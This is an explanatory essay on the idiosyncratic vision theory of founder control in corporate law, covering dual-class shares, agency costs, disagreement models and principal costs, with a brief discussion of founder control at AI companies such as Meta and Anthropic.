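# The idiosyncratic vision theory of founder control and its application to AI founders

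## Shares, votes and why founders want control

The idiosyncratic vision theory is an account from corporate law and economics of why founders insist on controlling their companies. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argued that a founder wants control so that she can carry out a strategy that outside investors cannot fully evaluate and might stop halfway if they had the votes. They concluded that corporate law should protect a founder's control as well as the investors who back her. Most earlier scholarship had treated control as a way for the founder to enrich herself and had concentrated on limiting the damage to everyone else.

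### What a share carries

A share ordinarily gives its owner a claim on profits and a vote. After the company has paid its suppliers, employees and lenders, whatever remains belongs to the shareholders in proportion to their holdings. Economists call this claim cash-flow rights and the votes control rights. Shareholders vote to elect the board of directors, which hires and fires the chief executive, and to decide a few large matters such as mergers.

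In the simplest arrangement, each share has one vote, so a person with a right to 30% of the profits also has 30% of the votes. A company's charter can set a different rule. Goshen and Hamdani give the example of a company with ten shares that have equal rights to profits. One share carries 51% of the votes, and the other nine carry 49% between them. A founder who keeps the first share and sells the rest receives $10 of every $100 the company pays shareholders, but she wins every vote decided by a simple majority. The gap between her percentage of the votes and her percentage of the cash-flow rights, here 41 points, is called the wedge.

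Real companies usually reach the same result by giving some shares more votes than others. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) cites a census of US companies from 1995 to 2002 in which the most common design gave the public one vote per share and insiders ten. If a founder owns a fraction *f* of all the shares, and only hers have ten votes, her fraction of the votes is 10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*). She has a majority if *f* exceeds 1/11, or about 9.1%. Most insiders in the census kept far more than this minimum. On average, insiders had about 60% of the votes and 40% of the cash-flow rights.

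### Dispersed, concentrated and dual-class ownership

Under dispersed ownership, many shareholders each own a small part of the company and no one has enough votes to control it. Professional managers run the company, but they can lose their jobs if shareholders vote out the board or if a buyer acquires a majority of the shares over the managers' objections, which is called a hostile takeover. Boards have legal defences against both, which often weaken the threat. Dispersed ownership is usual in the United States and Britain.

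Under concentrated ownership, each share carries one vote, but a single person, family or firm owns enough shares, usually more than half, to control the vote. Nobody can outvote this controller or buy the company without her consent. To keep that control, she must leave much of her own money in the company. Most public companies in the world have a controller of some kind. Goshen and Hamdani cite one survey in which only about 37% of Western European firms had widely scattered shareholders, and another in which more than two-thirds of East Asian firms had a single controlling shareholder.

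A dual-class structure, which has two or more kinds of shares with unequal votes, gives a founder the same security with a much smaller stake. Google and Facebook both went public with this structure. In 2016, Goshen and Hamdani still described it as infrequent, citing an older study that found it in 6% of companies going public.

Listing with unequal votes has since become common in the US. Adams and Ferreira found that the share of newly listed companies with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Ritter (2026) reports 6.6% and 41.1% for the same years in *Initial Public Offerings*, largely because the two counts exclude different companies. Both series cover only new listings, not all listed companies. The yearly figures vary widely because few companies list in a given year. Ritter's 2025 figure represents 37 of 90 companies, and his 2024 figure was 22.2%. Adams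 and Ferreira's averages over longer periods are steadier.

| US companies going public | Unequal votes, 2000–2012 | Unequal votes, 2013–2025 | Same, weighted by company value, 2000–2012 | Same, weighted by company value, 2013–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 8.6% | 38.0% | 45.6% | 63.1% |
| Other | 10.6% | 22.9% | 25.6% | 38.8% |
| All | 10.0% | 25.9% | 32.3% | 48.1% |

Founders account for much of the change. Before 2013, 39.7% of companies with unequal voting rights had a founder as chief executive when they listed, compared with 38.1% of other companies. From 2013 on, the figures were 49.6% and 37.7%.

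Founders now control several leading AI companies, and they hold strong and opposed views about the technology. Mark Zuckerberg has more than 61% of the votes at Meta, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, a shareholder proposal for equal voting. In Meta's first-quarter results (2026), he said the company was on track to "deliver personal superintelligence to billions of people". Elon Musk has over 80% of the votes at SpaceX, a rocket and AI company, and about 42% of the cash-flow rights. Anthropic's prospectus, by contrast, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single share, although a separate trust elects most of the board, according to the company's *Form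 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If the law should protect a founder's vision from her investors, it matters to shareholders and non-shareholders alike whether that protection covers a belief that AI could be catastrophic, and whether it equally covers a determination to build it first.

### Agency costs and private benefits

People who run a company with investors' money may serve their own interests at the investors' expense. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs, and Goshen and Hamdani divide them into mismanagement and taking. Mismanagement occurs when a manager stops working hard, buys other companies merely to run a bigger one, or spends money on making herself hard to remove. Taking occurs when a controller awards herself excessive pay or has the company buy supplies at an inflated price from another business she owns.

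A benefit that a controller gains in this way is called a private benefit of control because the other shareholders don't share in it. Private benefits need not be money. Running a famous company can bring pride, social standing or political influence, and some of these cost the other shareholders little or nothing.

The less of the company a controller owns, the more tempted she is to take from it. Suppose she moves $10 from the company's account to her own. If she owns 10% of the shares, $1 of that money was already hers and she gains $9 at the other shareholders' expense. If she owns 60%, she gains only $4. Goshen and Hamdani therefore rate the risk of taking as high in dual-class companies and medium under concentrated ownership. They rate the risk of mismanagement as high in dual-class companies but low under concentrated ownership, where the controller bears most of the loss from her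 own mistakes. They rate both risks as low under dispersed ownership, because shareholders can dismiss the managers. That low rating for mismanagement seems generous, since the managers own little of the company and, as Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge, can be hard to remove.

### The puzzle of the controller

Keeping control of a company has serious drawbacks. A controller with most of her fortune in the company may lose nearly all of it if the company fails, whereas an ordinary investor can spread her savings over hundreds of companies and will barely notice one failure. The controller also cannot sell freely, because a large enough sale would end her control, and she has to spend time running the company or supervising its managers.

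A founder could sell her shares, put the money into a diversified portfolio, and let the company hire her as chief executive at a salary that reflects her talent. Goshen and Hamdani begin by asking why so many founders refuse this bargain. Unequal votes let a founder sell most of her shares and stay in control, but investors who fear agency costs will pay less for shares with weak voting rights, so keeping control still costs her money.

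### Control as a means of taking value

The standard explanation for why founders want control is that a controller can take value from the other shareholders. *A Rent-Protection Theory of Corporate Ownership and Control* (Bebchuk, 1999) applies this idea to an owner who is about to take her company public. If these private benefits are large and she doesn't keep control, rivals will try to seize it and collect the benefits themselves, so she may prefer to keep it. Keeping control also helps when a buyer comes along who would run the company better, because the original shareholders can then hold out for more of the gain. The theory predicts that public companies will tend to have controllers in countries where private benefits are large.

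International comparisons support the prediction. Concentrated ownership is more common in countries where the law protects small shareholders poorly, and buyers there pay larger premiums for controlling blocks. If a buyer pays $15 a share for a block while the remaining shares trade at $10, researchers usually infer that control gives the buyer something the other shareholders will not receive.

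Goshen and Hamdani object that this explanation implies most of the world's controllers are opportunists, and that it cannot explain why there are many controllers in countries with strong investor protection, such as the United States. They also point to private-equity funds, which buy companies to reorganise and resell them. These funds sometimes pay a premium for control and then profit by raising the value of the whole company, without any self-dealing. A premium is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the buyer intends to take value from other shareholders.

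These objections limit the theory without refuting it. Bebchuk predicts more controllers where private benefits are larger, which is compatible with some controllers existing everywhere. Non-monetary benefits might explain the remaining controllers. Gilson (2006), in *Controlling Shareholders and Corporate Governance*, distinguished these benefits from monetary ones and argued that they can sustain controlling owners even where the law stops theft. But prestige does not always produce a controller. *Rethinking Private Benefits of Control* (2024) gives the example of Real Madrid and Barcelona, two of the world's most famous football clubs, which belong to their fans and have no controlling shareholder. Goshen and Hamdani mostly set Gilson's explanation aside, because they assume that founders and investors value control for its effect on their returns and not for its own sake. If that assumption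 is wrong, non-monetary benefits could also explain much of what their theory covers.

### Control as a reward for monitoring

A kinder explanation is that controllers are being compensated for monitoring managers. A shareholder with a tiny stake has little reason to do this, since she pays for the effort and the other shareholders get nearly all the benefit. A controller has enough at stake to watch managers closely, but her wealth is undiversified and her shares are hard to sell, so she will want something extra in return. In *Contracting About Private Benefits of Control*, Gilson and Alan Schwartz argued that monetary private benefits can provide this compensation, and that there is an optimal level of them. Their companion article, *Constraints on Private Benefits of Control* (2013), acknowledged that controllers have an incentive to take too much. It proposed that courts review suspect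 transactions afterwards, because a ban on controlled structures would eliminate their advantages along with the abuses.

Goshen and Hamdani ask why monitoring should require control. Supervising managers is already the board's job, and a company could pay its directors to do it better. Good incentive contracts may be hard to write in countries with weak courts and financial markets, but that would not explain why only some companies within a country have controllers. And although shareholders may struggle to remove a bad board, they have even less chance of removing an incompetent majority owner.

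They add that investors who value a controller's monitoring can pay for it openly. If a founder is selling half of a company worth $100, and investors think her supervision is worth 2% of the company, they can pay $50 for 48% of the shares instead of 50%. They could also sign a consulting agreement with her, as one company did with the private-equity firm Bain Capital in the 1990s. The agreement is the better substitute because it can tie payment to later performance, whereas she keeps the extra shares whether or not she monitors. Either way, investors know in advance what they are paying, which they don't when a controller decides for herself what to take from the company.

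Controllers may also fail to monitor managers well. Kastiel (2015), in *Executive Compensation in Controlled Companies*, argued that controllers may overpay managers because of friendship or business ties, or because generous pay helps controllers extract benefits for themselves. Kastiel expected unequal votes to make the problem worse, which would weaken the argument that a dual-class founder keeps managers honest.

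Goshen and Hamdani do not deny that private benefits motivate some controllers. But they argue that a founder who meant to share all profits fairly would still want control, because investors might lose faith in her idiosyncratic vision (roughly, her sincere belief that her strategy will beat the market) before it had time to work. Their example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted cars to sell at once, while he wanted to perfect the design, and they eventually shut the firm down. The same quarrel at his second company ended with the investors replacing him. He insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. The investors who had replaced him also did well. Their firm became Cadillac and succeeded with the car he had designed.

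## What counts as an idiosyncratic vision

Goshen and Hamdani define a founder's idiosyncratic vision as her belief "that a proper implementation of her strategy will produce above-market returns". The belief must rest on grounds that outsiders cannot fully observe or verify, and the founder must expect the extra returns to be money that all shareholders will receive in proportion to their holdings. The definition covers many people who would not normally be called visionary, and it leaves out several common reasons founders want control.

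### The elements of the definition

The founder must sincerely believe in her strategy, but she doesn't have to be right or even reasonable. Goshen and Hamdani imagine investors who consult experts and hear from all of them that the idea is impossible, and the founder in this example still has a vision. They say their argument doesn't require a way to pick winners in advance or an estimate of how often founders succeed, only that many entrepreneurs act on such beliefs and some succeed. This modest premise gives the law a reason to let founders pursue their visions, but without a success rate nobody can say how far it should go.

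An entrepreneur can have an idiosyncratic vision without inventing anything. Goshen and Hamdani give the example of an entrepreneur who opens a shoe store on a street that already has ten, because she thinks she can do better. A vision might also concern marketing, a neglected group of customers, or a way of motivating employees. Non-founders can have one too. A private-equity fund has a vision if it buys a struggling conglomerate with famous brands and expects its own management methods to raise profits. The manager of a large, mature company also has one if she sincerely expects her strategy to beat the competition.

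The belief can be about the strategy or about the founder's own ability to carry it out. Investors who lose faith in the strategy will want to change course or close the business, while those who like the strategy but doubt the founder will want to keep the business and replace her.

"Above-market" means more than the same resources would earn elsewhere, and the founder's resources include her time and effort as well as her money. Suppose she invests $1 million and gives up a $200,000 salary for a year. If similar investments return 10%, she needs more than $1.3 million back to beat the market. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge their argument would still work if she expected only a normal return on everything she put in, but they specify above-market returns because they think this describes entrepreneurs more accurately.

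A stricter requirement is that shareholders split the returns in proportion to their holdings. If a founder owns 20% of a company and her strategy adds $50 million to its value, she gets $10 million and the other shareholders get $40 million. A founder who cares only about benefits to people outside the company has no idiosyncratic vision in this sense. This restriction matters for beliefs about the dangers of AI.

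Only the part of the founder's valuation that outsiders don't accept is idiosyncratic. Goshen and Hamdani illustrate this with an imaginary auction of the business idea in which every bidder knows all the facts. The founder will bid more than outside investors because of her vision. If the investors stop at $100 million and she would bid $130 million with enough money, her vision accounts for the $30 million difference.

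### Hidden facts and differing judgments

Investors may value a company less than its founder does because they know less about it, a problem called asymmetric information. The founder may have seen a prototype work but not want to publish the details because competitors could copy them. She also knows how hard she has worked. Investors who see only a missed deadline cannot easily tell whether she is lazy, incompetent or unlucky.

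A difference of opinion, by contrast, remains even when both sides have the same facts. A founder and an investor can read the same test results and sales figures and still disagree about whether customers will want the product in five years. The founder's judgment may come from experience or intuition, and she may have nothing to show investors except her conviction.

Goshen and Hamdani treat both hidden facts and differences of opinion as sources of a conflict that more monitoring, investigation or disclosure cannot overcome. That claim seems too strong for some hidden facts. An independent engineer could inspect a prototype under a confidentiality agreement and tell investors whether it works, though no inspection will show what customers will want in five years. The auction example also depends entirely on differing judgments, because every bidder has the same facts. The theory therefore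 depends heavily on differences of opinion, which economists were slow to accept.

### Why economists resisted differences of opinion

Economists had reasons to distrust the idea of a vision. In a competitive market, investments should earn only the normal return, so anyone who expects to beat the market is probably mistaken. And if two people are rational and have the same information, it is unclear why they would reach different conclusions.

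Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors must be equal, even if the two people have different information. A person's prior is the probability she gives to an event before she sees her own evidence, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. The posteriors are common knowledge if each person knows the other's, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

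Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people start by thinking every possible bias is equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these figures, each can work out what the other saw. Both now know the coin has come up heads once and tails once, so both revise their estimate to 1/2.

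Working out the other person's evidence is harder if neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin. Someone who reports 2/3 may have seen one head and no tails, or three heads and one tail. The two may then have to exchange revised estimates several times, but the theorem implies that they will eventually agree.

The proof starts with the set of all situations that remain possible given what is common knowledge between the two people. In every one of these situations, the first person's posterior is *q*₁, whatever her evidence, so the probability of the event across the whole set is also *q*₁. The same reasoning for the second person gives *q*₂. But people with the same prior must assign the same probability to the event across the same set, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

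Suppose a founder puts her company's chance of success at 70% and an investor puts it at 30%. If they share a prior and trust each other, each should treat the other's estimate as evidence and keep revising until they agree. But a founder raising money has an obvious reason to exaggerate, so that trust is often missing. If the investor doubts that 70% is her real estimate, the theorem's conditions do not hold, and the two can continue to disagree even with a common prior.

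Goshen and Hamdani summarise the theorem loosely, as showing that two people with common knowledge about past events must agree about the likelihood of future ones. Their summary omits the common prior, the assumption that matters most for their own theory. Two people with different priors can have the same evidence, know exactly what the other thinks, and still disagree.

The game theorist John Harsanyi argued that rational people should not have different priors, because any difference in their probabilities should come from a difference in their information. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily about probabilities, which might be evidence against Harsanyi's view. But he did not think this settled the matter, because each person might believe the other had made a systematic error of the kind that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman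 documented.

Hanson and Cowen (2007) took a harsher view in *Are Disagreements Honest?*. They argued that random influences on belief, together with each person's prior that he reasons better than others, could explain typical disagreements. People seem to reject such self-favouring priors when they criticise somebody else. A founder who is convinced that only she can run her company may be reasoning in this way. Her belief can still be sincere, which is all the definition requires, but investors have good reason to discount it.

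Disagreement can come from ambiguity aversion, a dislike of bets whose odds are unknown, rather than from self-regard. *Ambiguity, Disagreement, and Allocation of Control in Firms* (2015) models a company whose insider and outside shareholders disagree for this reason. In the model, the best way to govern the company depends partly on what else the outsiders own.

### Disagreement in models of control

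The resistance to differences of opinion also affected which theories economists published. In *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, Bolton (2014) describes how he and Philippe Aghion developed an influential model of who should control a company. They began by observing that no contract can specify every future decision, so somebody must have the power to make the rest. Who holds this power matters only if the entrepreneur and the financier would use it differently. At first, Bolton and Aghion assumed that the two would disagree because entrepreneurs are usually more optimistic about risky investments.

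The assumption led to the plausible result that the entrepreneur would insist on control when she was much more optimistic than the financier and give it up when their views were closer. If the gap between their views tended to widen as the company's prospects improved, an ordinary loan could produce this arrangement, because a lender takes control only when the borrower defaults.

But Bolton recalls that other contract theorists were not ready to accept incomplete contracts and differences of opinion in the same paper. He and Aghion received "almost unanimous advice" to drop the differences of opinion. In their 1992 model, the entrepreneur and the financier instead wanted different things because the entrepreneur enjoyed private benefits. Private benefits are therefore prominent in this literature partly because of professional convention, so their prominence is weaker evidence about what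 founders want than it might seem.

*Disagreement and the Allocation of Control* (Van den Steen, 2010) bases its analysis on differing priors. In the model, people value control because they think their own decisions are better than other people's, and they value it more when they disagree more.

Suppose a project pays $100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, and a founder and an investor will split the proceeds equally. The founder thinks plan A has a 70% chance of success and plan B a 40% chance. The investor has the same facts but gives plan A 40% and plan B 70%. The founder expects to receive $35 if she chooses the plan and $20 if the investor does. Control is therefore worth $15 to her, even though she plans to take nothing beyond her half, and it is worth $15 to the investor for the same reason. If each gave their preferred plan a 60% chance and the other plan 50%, control would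 be worth only $5 to each of them.

Van den Steen also concludes that one person should have all of a project's income and all of the control. In the example, if the founder is in charge, she values the investor's half of the proceeds at $35 and he values it at $20, so both would be happy for her to buy it at a price in between. A founder who needs outside money usually cannot afford this. Still, the result favours giving more of the profits to whoever has more control, which is the opposite of what a dual-class structure with a large wedge does.

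A founder who has control still depends on people who may think she is wrong. In another model, Van den Steen considers a manager and a subordinate who openly disagree, though neither has private information. The manager must choose between persuading the subordinate and relying on authority. *The Limits of Authority* shows that when people's priors differ, motivation and coordination place conflicting demands on who should have authority.

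In these models, a founder can want control without wanting private benefits, but it can be hard to tell which motive she has. In the example above, a founder who agreed with the investor about the odds would expect $20 from plan A and $35 from plan B. She would still choose plan A if the pride of carrying it out were worth more than $15 to her. An outsider who saw only her choice could not tell whether she made it out of pride or because she was more optimistic than the investor.

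Bolton similarly considers a model with private benefits in a way more general than one with differing beliefs, because it can reproduce the effects of differing beliefs, while the reverse is not always possible. Goshen and Hamdani quote his account of the advice he received, but their quotation stops just before this remark. Bolton adds that the private-benefits model's predictions about how investors and entrepreneurs divide profits and control fit the contracts that venture capitalists write.

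### Motives that resemble a vision

Goshen and Hamdani count a founder's talent as a source of idiosyncratic vision only when outsiders cannot fully appreciate the returns it will bring. Suppose a founder and her investors agree that her management will add $20 million to the company. Her talent is then not a source of idiosyncratic vision, even if they haggle over her pay. A celebrated founder may therefore have less of a vision than an unknown one, because the market has already priced in her reputation.

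Pride, fame and political power don't count as idiosyncratic vision, because only the founder enjoys them. According to *Rethinking Private Benefits of Control*, the former Delaware judge Leo Strine described control of a culturally prominent business as a tool for socializing with athletes, supermodels and hip-hop stars.

Private benefits in money fail the same test and usually harm the other shareholders more. For example, a founder might expect her strategy to beat the market and also plan to have the company rent offices from her at twice the going rate. She has a vision, but her sincere belief in it does not justify taking money from the company through the inflated rent.

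Goshen and Hamdani assume that neither founders nor investors value control for its own sake, but most founders probably have mixed motives. Investors could test a founder's motives by offering her a pay package worth as much as she expected to earn from her vision. Goshen and Hamdani say that she might agree to give up control in exchange, but a founder who loved running the company would want more. Control is valuable to a founder because investors expect less from her vision than she does. For the same reason, they will seldom make such an offer, so her motives are difficult to test.

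Pacces (2009), in *Control Matters*, built a related theory on the entrepreneur's satisfaction in bringing a company to success, which Goshen and Hamdani set aside. He calls this satisfaction an idiosyncratic private benefit and distinguishes it from the harmful private benefits that come from taking from the company or mismanaging it. The satisfaction initially costs the other shareholders nothing.

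His example is a former bicycle racer whose company develops wheels and tyres that together make bicycles 10% faster. She works hard and shares the profits fairly. But supplying the leading race team gives her satisfaction beyond the sales it brings, and she values this satisfaction at half the company's market value. A Dutch bicycle maker then proposes to buy the company and use the technology to make everyday cycling easier, which would double the company's value. She will sell only if the buyer pays her a premium for the satisfaction she would give up.

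Pacces argues that the law should let the founder collect this premium. Entrepreneurs invest effort and talent that outsiders cannot observe, and some would not if a buyer could later remove them without compensation. The other shareholders may dislike the premium because it reduces their share of the gain from the sale, but without the founder's earlier work there would probably have been no successful company to sell.

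The two theories are closer than this example suggests. In his algebra, Pacces sets the entrepreneur's private benefit equal to α(SB* − SB₁), where α is her fraction of the shares, SB* is what the shares would be worth under the best imaginable management, and SB₁ is what investors expect them to be worth. If she owns 40% of a company that investors value at $100 million and she thinks it could be worth $150 million, her private benefit is $20 million. Goshen and Hamdani would describe the same $20 million as her share of the return on her vision.

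The theories differ mainly in how the founder receives the money. In *Control Matters*, a buyer pays her a premium that the other shareholders do not get. For Goshen and Hamdani, her strategy succeeds and every share gains equally. They can therefore better explain what investors gain from the founder's control, provided that she really wants the money.

### Testing the definition on Ford and Jobs

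Henry Ford easily meets most of the conditions. He had a belief about how to design and produce cars but, as Goshen and Hamdani point out, he did not invent the automobile, owned no valuable intellectual property in the technology, and had hundreds of competitors. Investors in his first firm, the Detroit Automobile Company, could see that his perfectionism was causing delays, but they could not reliably tell whether more time would produce a better business. After losing that firm, he kept the same approach at his next, the Henry Ford Company, which suggests that he was sincere.

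The Henry Ford Company's investors kept Ford's design when they replaced him with Henry Leland, so they evidently thought the car was good. They disagreed with Ford about whether it was ready, or whether he was the right person to run the company. Since they could examine the design, this looks more like a difference of opinion than a lack of information. Cadillac's success suggests that the investors were right to think the car could sell, although nobody can know whether Ford would have earned more by continuing to refine it.

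It is less clear that Ford wanted control only for the sake of financial returns. The Star Tribune reports many signs that he would have liked to run a car business without directors, investors or other "parasites", as he called them, but he needed outside money to start the Ford Motor Company in 1903. He may have valued independence for its own sake, and his later court battle with two shareholders, the Dodge brothers, raises doubts about how willingly he shared profits. He probably had both a vision and other motives for wanting control.

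Steve Jobs's defeat at Apple in 1985 shows that a vision can be about selling an existing product. According to Goshen and Hamdani, Jobs wanted the board to adopt his strategy for selling more of the Macintosh Office, a set of products for businesses. The directors sided with the chief executive, John Sculley, and Jobs had to leave the Macintosh division and then the company. The directors heard his case and rejected it, so this too looks like a difference of opinion, though they may also have doubted Jobs himself. His later successes with other products do not show that the 1985 strategy would have worked.

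Goshen and Hamdani use Ford's story effectively to show how much a founder values control when investors object to her plans. They do not claim that entrepreneurs are always right, and the story is poor evidence about whether investors should give founders control, because Ford and Jobs are famous for what they achieved later. An investor would also need to know about the founders whom nobody could remove and who kept perfecting their designs until the money ran out.

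## The argument from vision to insulated control

Goshen and Hamdani start from an ordinary fact about business, that plans take time, and finish with a claim about what courts should do. Their argument has six premises:

1. A strategy takes time and many separate decisions to carry out.
2. Setbacks along the way make investors doubt the strategy or the founder, even when both are sound.
3. No contract can settle in advance what the company should do in every situation.
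4. Whoever has control therefore decides what happens when the founder and the investors disagree.
5. Some visions succeed, and all shareholders then gain in proportion to their holdings.
6. A founder and her investors can therefore both gain by agreeing at the start that she will decide.

They conclude that the law should let the founder and investors make this agreement and should hold investors to it. On this view, investors have sold the founder her insulation, meaning her protection from being removed or overruled by other shareholders.

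### Closing or continuing

Suppose a company has missed its targets. It can close now and pay its shareholders $60 million, or continue and pay them $300 million with probability *p* and otherwise nothing. The founder believes *p* is 0.4, which makes continuing worth $120 million, or $60 million more than closing. The investors believe *p* is 0.1, which makes continuing worth $30 million, or $30 million less than closing. She would therefore continue, and they would close.

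Continuing is better than closing if 300*p* exceeds 60, so *p* must exceed 0.2. Either side can make the right decision with a wrong estimate of *p*. If the true *p* is 0.25, continuing is worth $75 million, so the founder is right to continue even though she overestimated its value by $45 million. If the true *p* is 0.15, continuing is worth $45 million, so the investors are right to close even though they were too pessimistic.

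The outcome would not settle the argument either, because a company with a 10% chance of success sometimes succeeds and one with a 40% chance usually fails. Suppose an observer initially considers the founder's estimate of 40% and the investors' estimate of 10% equally likely to be correct. The observer should then give the founder's estimate a 40% chance of being correct if the company fails and an 80% chance if it succeeds. Goshen and Hamdani can explain why both sides want the votes in this situation, but they offer no way to tell which side is right.

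### Time, setbacks and unfinished contracts

A long project doesn't by itself require insulated control, because investors can value profits that are years away. Google's founders cited such a project when they defended their control in a December 2011 letter to shareholders, which Goshen and Hamdani quote. They wrote that the first Android phone had taken over three years to ship and that the operating system had needed another three to reach critical mass.

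Goshen and Hamdani reply that markets may be short-sighted, but acknowledge that this is controversial. Goshen and Squire cite research on both sides in *Principal Costs* (2017) and find no clear winner. The argument does not require short-sighted markets, though. The investors in the example are perfectly patient and want to close only because they think *p* is low.

Investors' doubts are often justified. A founder who knows that her business is doomed has the same reason to ask for more time as one who is about to succeed. Goshen and Squire reply that investors have difficulty telling these founders apart. Bad results can come from a self-serving manager, a misleading measure such as a temporarily low share price, bad luck, or incompetence. They argue that only incompetence gives investors clear grounds to dismiss a manager, since closer monitoring or better incentives may correct a capable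 but self-serving one. Investors who misread the cause may fire a good manager or keep a bad one who has been lucky.

In their example, Mark knows little about shares and hires an expert, Peggy, to invest his money. When returns are disappointing, Peggy tells him that the trouble is temporary, and he knows too little to judge whether she is right. Peggy may foresee this and choose shares that follow the market, so that she never has to explain a bad year. Mark's power to fire her then costs him money even if he never uses it. The example is less persuasive when the investors are venture capitalists, because judging founders is their job.

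Contracts cannot easily solve the problem. The two sides would have to specify how long the business may run, how much it may lose and what counts as failure. They cannot foresee everything, and a court may be unable to verify the facts a clause depends on. For example, a clause that let the founder continue only if *p* exceeded 0.2 would be useless, because no judge could determine *p*.

A contract can still limit a founder without foreseeing everything. Investors can supply money in stages, or they can lend it and take control if she fails to repay. Goshen and Hamdani describe both arrangements and note that staged funding lets investors decide whether the business continues, even if the founder makes every other decision. Their reasoning implies the objection that this gives investors the decision a founder most fears they will get wrong. But the two sides can also divide control by subject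 or limit the founder's control to a fixed period. Because contracts are incomplete, somebody needs the final say on whatever they leave open, but it doesn't follow that one person needs it on everything indefinitely.

A founder with a majority of the votes still depends on lenders and employees, and she may need to raise more money. Existing shareholders have much less influence over her. They can sell their shares, but Goshen and Squire point out that a sale to another investor takes no capital out of the company. If potential buyers share the investors' view in the example, the company will trade for about $30 million once the founder announces that she will continue, so shareholders who sell after the announcement will already have borne the loss.

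### From some successes to an agreement

Goshen and Hamdani assume only that some visions succeed, which doesn't show that investors gain on average. Suppose many companies reach the same point as the one in the example. Every founder believes *p* is 0.4, every group of investors believes it is 0.1, and in each company one side is exactly right. Continuing gains an average of $60 million where the founder is right and loses an average of $30 million where the investors are right. Shareholders therefore gain from founder control overall only if more than a third of the founders are right. If only a quarter are right, some visions still succeed, but shareholders lose an average of $7.5 million per company.

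Goshen and Hamdani could answer that the law doesn't need to know this fraction. Investors can estimate it and refuse to back a founder who wants too much control, or pay less for her shares. This answer depends largely on whether the agreement benefits both sides.

Suppose the founder owns 40% of the company. She values the right to continue at 40% of $60 million, or $24 million. The investors estimate that it costs them 60% of $30 million, or $18 million. If she pays them $20 million for it, perhaps by selling them shares more cheaply, each side thinks it has gained. If she owns only 10%, the right is worth $6 million to her and costs them $27 million, so they will not agree on a price. At the company's founding, both sides would scale these figures down because the dispute might never arise, but the comparison would be the same.

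Some of this mutual gain is an illusion. If the true *p* is 0.1, continuing loses $30 million on average, regardless of what the two sides pay each other. Both sides expect to profit because they disagree, just as two people who bet against each other both expect to win. Goshen and Squire offer a better reason for an agreement. Investors who know that they will misread some setbacks may limit their own power so that a good manager will take the job and attempt a plan that is hard to explain. Such an agreement can increase the company's value even if nobody is too optimistic.

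Evidence on why companies adopt unequal votes is less encouraging. *Bucking the Trend* (Field and Lowry, 2022) examined whether newly listed companies do so for efficiency or to protect managers' private benefits, and concluded that private benefits were the better explanation, especially where the wedge was large. According to Adams and Ferreira, part of Field and Lowry's evidence is that mutual funds appeared less willing to support these companies' directors. The funds' votes suggest that they disliked the arrangement, but don't show that they had paid too much for their shares.

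Aggarwal, Eldar, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *The rise of dual-class stock IPOs*, found that founders obtain a larger wedge when they have more bargaining power. Founders gained power as private capital became more plentiful and as new technology reduced their need for outside money. Cloud computing, for example, spared software companies the cost of their own servers. These results are compatible with a mutually beneficial agreement, because a strong bargainer can take most of the gain and still leave the other side better off. But they also mean that how much control a founder has is a poor guide to how much her strategy needs.

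The legal scholar Daniel Fischel argued that selling shares with weak votes can never harm the investors who buy them when a company goes public. R Street Institute's *The Demonization of Dual Class Shares* quotes his reasoning that investors who value votes will pay less for shares without them, so the company's organisers bear the cost. His argument assumes that buyers can estimate the risk, but Goshen and Squire acknowledge that managers sometimes obtain too much control by hiding facts about their honesty or ability.

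### Principal costs

Goshen and Squire turn the problem of mistaken investors into a general theory of how companies divide control. Investors cause principal costs when they exercise control, and managers cause agent costs when they do. Both kinds of cost can come from honest mistakes (competence costs) or self-serving conduct (conflict costs). Goshen and Squire treat a founder who has a larger share of the control than of the profits as an agent, so a dual-class founder's mistakes count as agent costs. In the example of the struggling company, each case in the table below loses $30 million of expected value.

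| | Honest mistake | Self-serving conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Investors decide (principal costs) | The true *p* is 0.3, but they think it is 0.1 and close | They know *p* is 0.3, but the largest investor needs cash and forces the company to close |
| Founder decides (agent costs) | The true *p* is 0.1, but she thinks it is 0.4 and continues | She knows *p* is 0.1 but continues to keep her job |

When investors give managers more control, principal costs fall and agent costs rise, though not necessarily by the same amount. Goshen and Squire imagine investors who hold all the control and consider giving up 1% of it. If this reduces principal costs by $100 and raises agent costs by $50, the company becomes worth $50 more. Let *d* be the fraction of control that managers have, *P*(*d*) the principal costs and *A*(*d*) the agent costs. The best structure minimises *P*(*d*) + *A*(*d*). If the best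 *d* lies between 0 and 1, it is the point at which a little more delegation would reduce principal costs by as much as it raises agent costs.

Goshen and Squire's imaginary Direct Democracy Company is at one extreme. Its thousands of shareholders can change its strategy at any time by voting on a website. Its managers would have little room to serve themselves, but the shareholders would be badly informed and want different things. No large public company works this way. The dual-class company is at the other extreme, with very low principal costs and potentially high agent costs. Goshen and Squire think it may suit technology companies that outsiders find hard to assess, and companies such as Berkshire Hathaway, whose shareholders recognise the managers' unusual skill.

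Goshen and Squire conclude that lawmakers should let each company choose its own structure unless the market has clearly failed. They also predict that no structure will consistently produce higher returns once researchers account for differences between companies and follow them for long enough. This prediction is hard to test because, if a study found that dual-class companies did worse, Goshen and Squire could say that it had missed a relevant difference or that a recent shock had left companies with outdated structures. The theory is more useful as a reminder to account for the cost of investors' mistakes than as evidence that companies have chosen well.

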